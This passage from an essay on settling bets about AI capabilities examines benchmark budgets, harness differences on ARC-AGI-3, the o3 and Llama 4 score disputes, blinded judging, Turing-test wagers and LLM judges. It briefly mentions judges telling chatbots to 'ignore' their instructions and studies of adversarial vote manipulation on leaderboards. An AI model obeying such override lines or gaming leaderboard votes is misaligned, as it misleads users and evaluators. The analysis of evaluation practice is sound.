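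Even an accurate time horizon may not hold for ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing some kinds of infrastructure code. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real research.

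I think METR's tasks do differ from real work, but that doesn't make its measurements wrong. METR says its tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have answers that a program can score, while much real work lacks all three. OpenAI only estimates how long tasks take people, and its figures cover only its own staff's work. So a bet on METR's chart is a poor substitute for a bet on whether AI will do researchers' jobs.

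### Budgets that hide attempts

Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph*, as METR itself acknowledges, that very few of METR's tasks punish mistakes. An agent can try something, see it fail and try again within what the tester counts as one run. So a limit of one attempt does little to restrict retries unless the tester also limits time, money or tokens.

AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its shorter cyber-security tasks, partly because without the limit they succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. Under the limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time but was unreliable on the sixth. With the limit removed, it solved the sixth on every attempt too.

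FrontierMath Erdős shows how much the budget can matter on very hard problems. It consists of 68 conjectures posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. Within an attempt, a model could test and revise its proof as often as the budget allowed.

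GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. A model that solves two could have a true success rate of about 1% to 10% on similar problems, and a model that solves none could have a rate of up to about 4%. These ranges overlap, so the scores alone don't prove that Astra is better. But Astra solved one of its two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four, counting later attempts with different budgets and set-ups, so luck is a poor explanation for its success on those two.

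Astra's score also depended on how its costs were counted. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness used GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572. During this run Astra also disproved a third conjecture, Erdős's problem 1, at an actual cost of $405. Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it because it exceeded the $300 limit. With a $500 limit, the score would have been three out of 68.

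They then made further attempts with larger budgets and other changes to the set-up, which brought the total to five. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) is firm that this is not a benchmark score:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
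| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Five out of 68 is 7%, but this isn't pass@k for any k, because the number of attempts and the budgets varied between problems. More attempts clearly helped. If Astra solves a problem one time in three, it has a 33% chance of solving it in the official run and a 70% chance of solving it at least once in three attempts. But Astra made 172 attempts at 56 other problems without solving any of them.

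The official run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solution. The $363 cost of Astra's proof of conjecture 548 is misleading on its own, because nobody knew beforehand which problems Astra would solve. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about AI results in mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not."

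Epoch AI uses a different rule for a related set, FrontierMath: Open Problems, running each model four times on every problem, according to *About FrontierMath* (2026). A model with a 16% chance of solving a problem on each run would have an about even chance of solving it at least once in four runs. A model's results on the two sets would therefore not be directly comparable, even if the problems were equally hard.

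By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by anyone. Many of the solutions came from a large collection of proofs that OpenAI released that month. Suppose Ana had bet Ben in August that GPT-6 Astra would solve at least four of the problems by the end of October. Ana would win if they counted all of Epoch AI's attempts, but lose if they counted only the official run. The list of 17 could not settle their bet because it includes problems solved by people and by other AI systems.

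## Which system was tested, and with what help

In September 2026 ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests how well AI systems handle unfamiliar problems, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same set of games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. If Ana had bet that "GPT-6 Astra will score at least 80% on ARC-AGI-3", she would have lost on the first score and won on the second, because each score applies to the whole system tested and her bet names only the model.

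### What can differ between two tests

Two tests of what looks like the same model can differ in at least six ways:

- The version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's launch post, notes that the GPT-5.6 Sol in its tables is slightly different from the one in ChatGPT's ordinary chat.
- The harness, which accounts for most of the gap between Astra's two scores.
- The tools. In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a route-finder, then programs to handle combat and predict patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.
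- The reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it acts. OpenAI's launch tables give each model's best score at any setting.
- The cost per task. A high score may depend on a budget that no customer would pay.
- Human help, which can include advice that people write into the harness beforehand.

### How ARC-AGI-3 is scored

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, rules and goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered only games that at least two of them completed. The test has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition.

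The score for each level compares the number of actions the AI took with a baseline from the human players:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. A level it doesn't finish scores zero. Later levels count for more, and credit for beating the humans is capped.

A system that finished every level with about 26% more actions than the human baseline would score about 63%. A system that matched the baseline on most levels and never finished the rest could get the same score. Astra's 62.7% is therefore not the percentage of games it solved.

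### Astra's two harnesses

The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface. Between moves, a model keeps only the notes it wrote in its visible replies. It loses the private reasoning it produced before each reply.

The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation gets too long, it uses compaction, which replaces older material with a condensed version.

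ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort. The costs here are the total for each run divided by the 55 games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost per game | Provider Adapter cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $475 | $315 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $678 | $330 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $740 | $342 |
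| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $874 | $351 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $694 | $387 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $905 | $426 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap between them is 36 points at max effort and 45 at high. Effort changed the score a lot in the Standard harness and very little in the Provider Adapter, where differences of a point or two could be luck because ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run.

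Oddly, Astra did twice as well in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with low reasoning, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why. A model with private reasoning switched off may do more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the Standard harness keeps.

The max effort setting was the cheapest overall in both harnesses, perhaps because Astra needed fewer moves. Even the cheapest run cost far more than the human testers, whom ARC Prize paid roughly $13 per game attempted plus $5 per game completed.

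### The case for the Standard harness

ARC Prize reports the Standard score because it allows an "apples-to-apples comparison across providers". If two models get the same interface and one scores higher, the difference can't come from a better harness. ARC Prize also believes a future AI with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions, so deciding what to write down is part of the test.

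ARC Prize was worried about harnesses from the start, because their designers can build in a strategy for the games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. With a harness from Duke University, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that success with such harnesses doesn't carry over to unseen games. But neither game was among the three the researchers worked from, so the harness apparently carried over to one new game and failed on another.

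The Standard scores are not perfectly comparable over time either. While testing a later model, ARC Prize changed the standard instructions to make the invitation to carry information forward more explicit. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* says that it would not retest the six earlier models because that would cost about $40,000. The model with the best score at the benchmark's release in March, 0.50%, therefore had slightly different instructions from Astra, which scored 62.7%. The change is unlikely to explain much of that gap, but it could matter when comparing models with similar scores.

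### The case for the Provider Adapter

OpenAI had made the best argument for the second harness in July, before Astra came out. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so Sol had access to its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

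OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and it runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming product. A harness that removes the reasoning after every move tests a set-up that few OpenAI customers would choose. The two settings contain no information about the games, so ARC Prize's objection to harnesses with built-in strategies doesn't apply to them. The human players whose actions set the baseline could also remember their thinking from one move earlier.

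François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted much of this. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he would allow general settings that a company did not develop for the test and that all its API customers can use. (An API lets other software send requests to a model.) He still ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons unequal, but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

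Journalists have disagreed about whether outside developers can use the adapter. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes it as inaccessible to rival developers, while TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says it uses documented features that any developer can call. Both can be true, because any customer can use these features with OpenAI's models, but a competitor can't run its own model through them.

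Which score to use depends on the claim. The 99.9% score is strong evidence that Astra can master these games when it runs with the memory features OpenAI sells. The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing Astra with models that ARC Prize tested in the Standard harness.

### "Saturates"

OpenAI's launch post said Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", meaning its score is so close to the maximum that the test can hardly measure further improvement. This is true with the Provider Adapter, but with the Standard harness Astra still scores 37 points below the maximum.

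The post's table then listed Astra's 99.9% next to scores from the official harness of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. According to a footnote, Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness with two settings changed, but readers would have to know how ARC Prize had tested the other models to see that the scores weren't comparable. TNW, which had repeated the comparison in its launch coverage, later pointed out that the like-for-like scores are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

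It would also be fair to compare the models with the same help. On a discussion forum, intenex quoted OpenAI's page as estimating that Sol would score around 30% with the same harness. The estimate is quoted second-hand, but it suggests that Astra is far ahead of Sol whether or not they have the same help.

Astra's lead over Opus 5 is harder to judge. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Opus 5 with the company's own harness. ARC Prize has not verified the claim, and it has shown with a demonstration program that anyone can score 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. If Opus 5 reached 99.95% on games that the harness's designers had not seen, Astra's 99.9% would not be evidence that Astra is the better model.

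A comparison can also mix scores from two sets of games. The Decoder's article in July ranked Sol's 38.3% above Opus 5's 30.2%, but OpenAI had used the public games, and ARC Prize doesn't report public scores on its official leaderboard. So the models had played different games in different harnesses.

### What a verified score certifies

When companies test their own models, they may choose different questions and instructions. ARC Prize started a programme called ARC Prize Verified to deal with this. Under ARC Prize's testing policy:

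- ARC Prize runs the test itself on the semi-private set, using test code that anyone can read. Companies must agree not to keep the questions.
- It mainly tests models that the public can use. A commercial API must bring in more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a company with many customers has less reason to tune a model for one test.
- Tools such as code execution are off unless ARC Prize says otherwise, and it never allows web search.
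- Each ARC-AGI-3 result carries the name of its harness, a cost at retail prices and replays of the games.
- It publishes results for an unreleased model within 30 days of the model's release.

An outside researcher can also ask for verification, but the full solution has to be open source and run within 12 hours. ARC Prize then compares the solution's scores on the public and semi-private sets. For ARC-AGI-3, the two scores must be within 15 percentage points of each other, since a larger gap may mean the researcher tuned the system to the public games.

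ARC Prize's practice doesn't always match its published policy. The policy caps a run at $10,000, but each of the twelve Astra runs cost more than $17,000. The policy also says that the public games are harder than the semi-private ones, while the paper says they are easier. Sol's official scores, 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private one, fit the paper's claim better.

AI companies donate to ARC Prize, which says that donors get no access to the hidden games and no influence over testing. A panel of academics reviews its methods but not each result. ARC Prize's verification is good evidence that the named system got the reported score on games its developer had not seen, at least before testing began. It doesn't show how much the score would vary if ARC Prize ran the test again.

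### The o3 that was tested and the o3 that was sold

In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, and ARC Prize tested a preview on its first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, which consists of puzzles with coloured grids. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports a score of 75.7% on 100 semi-private puzzles with six samples per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024. ARC Prize later estimated that the first run cost $26 per puzzle and the second $4,560, compared with about $5 to pay a person.

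OpenAI released o3 the following April. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize, 2025) reports that o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. At medium effort, o3 returned no answer on seven of the 100 puzzles. These counted as wrong, but solving all seven would have raised its score only to 60%.

At high effort, the released model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles, with 82% accuracy. ARC Prize left this result off the leaderboard. The answers that came back first were more likely to be right, and the missing puzzles tended to be ones the model had also failed at weaker settings, so 82% would have overstated its accuracy. Counting the missing puzzles as wrong would have given about 30%, which is probably too low.

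OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. It used less computing power, could handle images, and was trained further for chat and other products. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, but said that it had not trained the released version directly on them. Any of these changes could have lowered the score, and nobody has published a test that separates their effects. ARC Prize's December result was a sound measurement of the preview, but it was a poor guide to the performance of the model customers could buy four months later.

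The same change of model complicates the dispute over o3 and FrontierMath. Epoch AI measured about 10% for the released model in April 2025, compared with the roughly 25% OpenAI had announced the previous December. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to luck, and Epoch AI's larger set of problems can explain only part of it. A score of 25% on the earlier 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the set of 290 contained all 180, o3 would still score about 16% with those 45 answers, even if it solved none of the added problems.

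### Llama 4 on LMArena

LMArena ranks chatbots by having users vote between two anonymous answers. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put the model second on the leaderboard. Meta disclosed in small print that it had tested an experimental version "optimized for conversationality". The downloadable version was different, and it ranked around 32nd when LMArena added it a few days later.

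LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental model to please voters. TNW notes that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the company had fudged the results. The votes may have been genuine, but they were for a model that the public could not download and that shared its name with the downloadable version.

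In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that the problem went beyond one model. They found that LMArena let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the score they liked, and they counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI received 19.2% and 20.4% of all the site's voting data, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) together received 29.7%. In their experiments, training on such data improved a model's results on LMArena-style questions by up to 112% in relative terms.

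Choosing the best of many versions raises a score even if the versions are equally good. Suppose a company tests 27 of them and each score has a standard error of 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 20 points above the true value.

LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors and misleading statements. It said that no developer was treated unfairly, because all of them could submit as many models as they liked, and that it had published information on pre-release testing since March 2024. It also rejected the proposal to publish scores for every private version, because the public can't try unreleased models.

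LMArena is right that a developer may reasonably use votes to find the version people like best. If the site then collects enough new votes on the released version, the effect of luck in the original choice will also disappear from the score. But a developer with 27 private tests still has more chances to learn what voters like than one with a single test, and readers who see only the final score can't tell how much private testing came before it.

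### What an announcement has to state

For others to repeat a test, an announcement needs to give at least:

- the exact model version, the date of the test, and whether customers can use that version
- the harness, preferably with its code, including the instructions, the memory settings and the tools
- the reasoning effort, the limits on tokens, time and money, and the cost per task
- the version and part of the benchmark used, and whether the developer had seen the tasks or trained on similar ones
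- the number of runs, how the testers combined them, and what they did with missing answers
- how many versions or settings the developer tried before choosing the one it reports
- any help from people before, during or after the test
- who ran the test and marked the answers
- the same details for every rival's score in the table

Companies should also explain any number they revise. TNW, citing Fortune, reports that five figures in OpenAI's Astra post changed after publication. One score for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 5.5% to 11.5%, and the higher figure came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell. A draft for journalists had given 98.6% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. That matches ARC Prize's result at max effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the higher score from another setting.

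If the system is unreleased, outsiders can't repeat the test even with all of this information. An independent tester with access can confirm the score, as ARC Prize did for the o3 preview. That supports the company's claim to have built a system that can do the task at the stated cost. Without such a tester, people have to take the company's word for the score. Bets on unreleased systems in mathematical olympiads have the same problem. People may still be able to check the system's output. If it wrote a proof, mathematicians can confirm that the proof is correct, but they can't tell from reading it how many attempts the system made or whether someone helped.

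## Judges who do not know whose work they see

A program can check a numerical answer, but a person has to judge whether a translated lease is good enough. That person may expect machines to translate badly, or may be friends with one of the bettors. In blinded judging, the judges do not know which system or person produced the work.

### What to keep from the judges

Ana and Ben could keep three facts from the lawyers who judge their 20 leases:

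- Who made each translation. A lawyer who knows that a machine wrote it may search harder for mistakes, or may be so impressed that they forgive some.
- Which side a verdict helps. Ana wins if the lawyers accept 19 translations. A lawyer who knows this, and has accepted 18 with one to go, is deciding who gets the money.
- What the other lawyer thought. If one announces a verdict first, the other may go along with it, and the bettors have in effect one opinion instead of two.

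Hiding which model made a picture doesn't hide who would win the bet or what others have said about the picture. Surge AI's raters compared pictures from Imagen and DALL-E without knowing which model had made which. Gwern, the judge named in Alexander's bet, knew who would win if he accepted the pictures, and he gave his opinion after Alexander had given his.

Ana and Ben could also mix in 20 translations by professional translators. The lawyers would then not know which translations count towards the bet, and their verdicts on the human work would show how strict the lawyers are. If they accept only 17 of the 20 human translations, the professionals would also have missed the bet's standard of 19.

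### When style gives the machine away

Even with the name removed, the lawyers may recognize a machine's translation, for example because it has no typing errors or formats every clause in the same way. The bettors can put all the translations into one template and correct the spelling, but if they edit too much, the lawyers will be judging the editor's work.

After each lawyer has given all their verdicts, the bettors can ask them to guess the source of every translation, to test whether the blinding worked. If a coin toss decided whether each of 20 translations came from a person or a machine, random guessing would get 15 or more right only 2% of the time. A lawyer who does that well has probably recognised the machine's style. A lower score is only weak evidence that the blinding worked, because a lawyer who can recognise the source 65% of the time would still get fewer than 15 right in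 about three tests out of four.

A lawyer may correctly guess which translations are the machine's because they are worse, which is a fair reason to reject them, and a lawyer who guesses wrongly can still be prejudiced against machines. The bettors should therefore also check whether each lawyer was harsher on translations they thought were a machine's, including those written by people.

### How far judges agree

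The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. It can be misleading, because two judges who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads the work. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two lawyers judge the same 100 translations and each accepts 80. They both accept 70 and both reject 10, so they agree on 80%. If each had accepted 80% at random, they would be expected to both accept 64% and both reject 4%, agreeing on 68%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If each lawyer had accepted only half of the translations, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 80% agreement would have given a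 kappa of 0.6.

Judges can also agree on which work is better but differ in how many points they give. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) warns that high agreement can hide such differences. If a second economist ranked the exams in the same order as Caplan but gave each one eight points fewer, GPT-4's 66 would become 58, just below an A.

### The Kurzweil–Kapor wager

The most detailed public plan for judging a bet on AI dates from 2002, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet on the Turing test. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed this test in 1950. Judges exchange typed messages with people and a machine and try to tell which is which. Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass by the end of 2029, and Kapor bet against it. *Bet 1*, the wager's page on the Long Bets site, lists the stakes as $20,000, which will go to the winner's chosen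 charity.

*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules. A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name someone to fill it, and together they choose the third member. The committee then picks three judges and three human foils, the people the computer competes with. The judges must not know the foils personally or by reputation.

Each judge interviews all four candidates by text message for two hours each. That makes eight hours per judge and 24 in all. The foils and the computer all try to seem human, and they may invent their life stories. The computer has to meet two conditions:

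1. At least two of the three judges say that it is human.
2. Each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must be at least as high as the median ranks of two of the three foils.

The ranking prevents a win through generosity. A judge may call all four candidates human, but has to put them in order.

A win also depends partly on luck. If the judges couldn't tell the computer from the foils, and so each ranked the four candidates at random, the computer would meet the ranking condition 56% of the time. Its chance of passing would be lower because it also has to fool two judges.

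The outcome of the bet could therefore depend on how many trials the computer has to pass, which the rules don't specify. The 24 hours of interviews make up one trial, and a session must contain at least three. In three independent trials, a computer that is indistinguishable from a person would meet the ranking condition at least once 92% of the time, but all three times only 18% of the time.

The committee decides much else:

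- whether the judges are experts on AI or ordinary members of the public
- what instructions the judges, the foils and the computer receive
- what equipment they use, and how to prevent cheating
- what to do when the committee itself can't agree

Kurzweil, any other committee member or the Long Now Foundation may call a session and choose the computer. A committee member who calls a session before the final one in 2029 has to find the money for it, and the foundation can refuse to hold more than two of these early sessions. The rules don't name anyone to pay for the final session. If nobody holds a session, Kapor wins, however good AI has become.

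In April 2026 the wager's page still showed no outcome. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil did not treat the bet as settled when supporters of the chatbot Eugene Goostman announced that it had passed a Turing test in 2014. Forecasters have leaned towards Kurzweil. The Metaculus question by Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, stood at 85% in October 2025, and Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60% in July 2025. Manifold's traders must consider that the session might never take place, because their market resolves only on an announcement by the foundation. Metaculus' forecasters may have given that risk less weight.

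### Jones and Bergen's Turing test

Jones and Bergen (2026) ran a much shorter test on a much larger scale in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They recruited 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a site that pays research participants. In each game, a participant chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. The analysis covers 1,023 games.

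Some of the language models received only a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human, with some background information. Others also received a persona, which told them to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen included the old chatbot ELIZA to check that the judges could recognise a weak opponent. They later repeated the test on Prolific with 15-minute games, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. The table shows how often the judges chose the AI as the human:

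| AI system | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | not tested |
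| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

GPT-4.5 with the persona beat the 50% expected from random guessing in both groups, so judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person. Judges who are right only 27% of the time are detecting real differences and drawing the wrong conclusion from them, so a blinding check should not treat such low accuracy as evidence that judges couldn't tell the sources apart.

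Llama's result among the students is weaker evidence. Jones and Bergen count a model as passing if its score is not significantly below 50%, which is easier to achieve in a small test. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a pass in Finland from 36 games, in which the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. If the undecided games are left out, this result is compatible with judges being right as often as 67% of the time.

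Judges cited style, such as a typing error, as a reason for their verdict in 27% of games, and they asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most often right when they typed something strange or told the other side to ignore its instructions. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". Jones and Bergen say that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play a 19-year-old who uses slang.

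The study meets some of the wager's conditions:

| | Kurzweil–Kapor wager | Jones and Bergen |
|---|---|---|
| Text messages only | yes | yes |
| People and machine both try to seem human | yes | yes |
| Human foils per machine | three | one |
| Judges per trial or game | three | one |
| Time | two hours with each candidate | 5 or 15 minutes, shared between two candidates |
| How the machine passes | two of three judges call it human, and it ranks high enough | judges pick it about half the time or more |
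| Who runs the test | the wager's committee | the researchers |

The biggest difference is that judges in the 15-minute games had an average of seven and a half minutes for each candidate, a sixteenth of what the wager allows. When games lasted 15 minutes instead of five, judges on Prolific mistook Llama for the person less often, in 56% of games instead of 65%, but still did no better than chance. In two hours, a model may also contradict itself or forget what it said. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the five-minute figure, which some people treat as Turing's standard, comes from a prediction he made about computers around the year 2000 and was not part of his criterion for passing.

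The wager's rule that judges must not know the foils also matters. In a very small experiment, *Individual Turing Test* (2026) compared a real person's replies with imitations by language models. Five strangers chose some of the imitations at least as often as the real replies, while seven acquaintances chose the real replies most often. A judge who knew a foil could recognise that person without learning anything about how human the machine seems.

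### Blind votes on LMArena

LMArena, the site where Meta's Llama 4 got its disputed score, uses blinded judging with far more people. Users vote between two anonymous answers, and the site reported more than three million votes on over 400 models in 2025.

Hiding the names doesn't stop voters from rewarding the look of an answer. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, published a second ranking that allows for style. The usual ranking gives each model a score based on its wins and losses. With a style correction added, the calculation is roughly:

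chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + s × d))

The models' scores are a and b. The difference in style between their answers, such as how much longer A's answer is, is d, and s is the effect of that difference on votes. Suppose models A and B are equally good, but A writes longer answers and wins 60% of the votes. A would rank higher without the correction, but when s × d accounts for the extra votes, a and b come out equal.

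When the site, now called Arena, corrected for length and for the number of headings, lists and bold passages, the ranking changed. It later added a correction for emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival site that also corrects for how long answers take to load. None of these corrections can fully separate style from quality. A longer answer may win because it explains more, and then correcting for length unfairly lowers the model's score.

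Blinding also can't help with voters who don't check the facts. Surge AI describes a vote for an answer that treated a round 9-inch cake pan as the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. Surge AI has a commercial reason to pick bad examples, but this one shows that a blinded judge can still be wrong. Some votes may also be dishonest. Huang et al. (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, studied how attackers could vote consistently for or against a chosen model, and worked with the site's developers on defences.

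### Language models as judges

People are slow and expensive, so testers often use a language model as the judge. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) cites an early result in which GPT-4's choices between chat answers matched human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. If both answers win equally often, 80% agreement is a kappa of about 0.6. The result comes from ordinary chat, so it does not show that a model can judge a legal translation.

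The evidence on expert work is mixed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites one study in which models that received the same instructions as human evaluators gave ratings consistent with those of experts. It also cites studies in which models gave essays lower scores than human graders did and penalised small errors that people let pass.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested seven language models as judges, five of them from 2026. Each model read two answers and chose the better one. The pairs came from an existing test called CALM, which labels one answer in each pair as better. The researchers then changed something that should not matter, such as the order of the answers, and counted how many verdicts changed. They also sent the original questions twice and subtracted the number of verdicts that differed between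 the two runs.

Swapping the order of the two answers changed 37% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts and 21% of GPT-4o's, but at most 6% for the models from 2026. Other biases remain. All five new models too often stopped choosing the better answer when the researchers padded it with unnecessary words. An emotional tone or an invented citation could have the same effect, although marking an answer down for an invented citation may be reasonable.

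On questions from real users, the five models chose the labelled answer 72% to 80% of the time before any changes. Some of the labels are doubtful, so choosing a different answer was not necessarily an error.

Showing the models' names did not clearly bias any of the new judges, but testers still have good reason to hide them. Lukassen and colleagues did not test whether a judge favours its own work. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that models judging answers about images tend to do so, and *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels naming the author can shift verdicts in either direction. A judge may also recognise an author by style. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reuses 557 pairs of Jones and Bergen's conversations to test whether language models can pick out the human.

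Newer systems called typed decision models give a probability for each possible verdict but no explanation. Lukassen and colleagues found them 37 times cheaper than the 2026 language models, but more biased. Rewriting the better answer in emotional language cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. All eight they tested were also sensitive to the order of the answers, but a tester can remove that bias by asking in both orders and averaging the two probabilities.

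Adding more AI judges may help less than adding more people, because AI judges can make the same mistakes even if none of them has seen another's verdict. Lukassen and colleagues found that the same questions tended to mislead both the language models and the typed decision models. If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time, a majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but 20% of the time when they always make the same mistakes.

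### When everyone knows whose work it is

Sometimes the judges can't avoid knowing the source. Caplan will know that an AI wrote the exam answers he grades for his bet, and he will know which grades would cost him money. If a company announces that its system has proved a famous conjecture, every mathematician who checks the proof will know where it came from.

A rubric, a list of what earns marks, limits how far a judge can bend the standard. It has to be written before anyone sees the work. Alexander's terms, for example, had no rule for whether a ball that looks orange in yellow light counts as red. Yes-or-no questions help most. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites a study in which checklists of such questions raised agreement. For a lease, the list might include whether the rent, the dates and each party's duties are correct.

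Several graders can also mark the work separately and compare their marks only afterwards, as olympiad graders do. If each bettor chooses one grader and those two choose a third, as in the Kurzweil–Kapor committee, neither side controls the result. In Caplan's bet, Caplan grades alone, and his grade can be appealed to another economist. This takes fewer graders, but the second economist will know what grade Caplan gave and who appealed.

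Publishing the output lets people other than the judges look for mistakes. Alexander's readers could object to the stained glass and the colour of the ball because he had posted the pictures. Caplan's readers could also compare GPT-4's answers with his marks. To avoid contamination, though, Caplan should not post any exams until he has graded all the exams for the bet.

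## Claims announced before they were checked

Some capability claims reach the news before anyone outside the company has seen the work and had a chance to check it for mistakes. A premature declaration is an announcement made before the evidence meets the standard for that claim. For example, a claim that a model has proved a theorem requires a complete proof without errors, and a benchmark score must follow the benchmark's rules.

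A claim that an AI system can do something is premature if the evidence at the time doesn't support it, even if the system can do it. For example, Alexander's announcement in 2022 that he had won his bet was premature, though he did win it in 2025.

Announcements usually go wrong in one of four ways:

1. The evidence does not meet the standard.
2. The announcer lowers the standard without making that clear.
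3. Nobody else can repeat the result.
4. The result is right, but someone else had it first.

### One case of each

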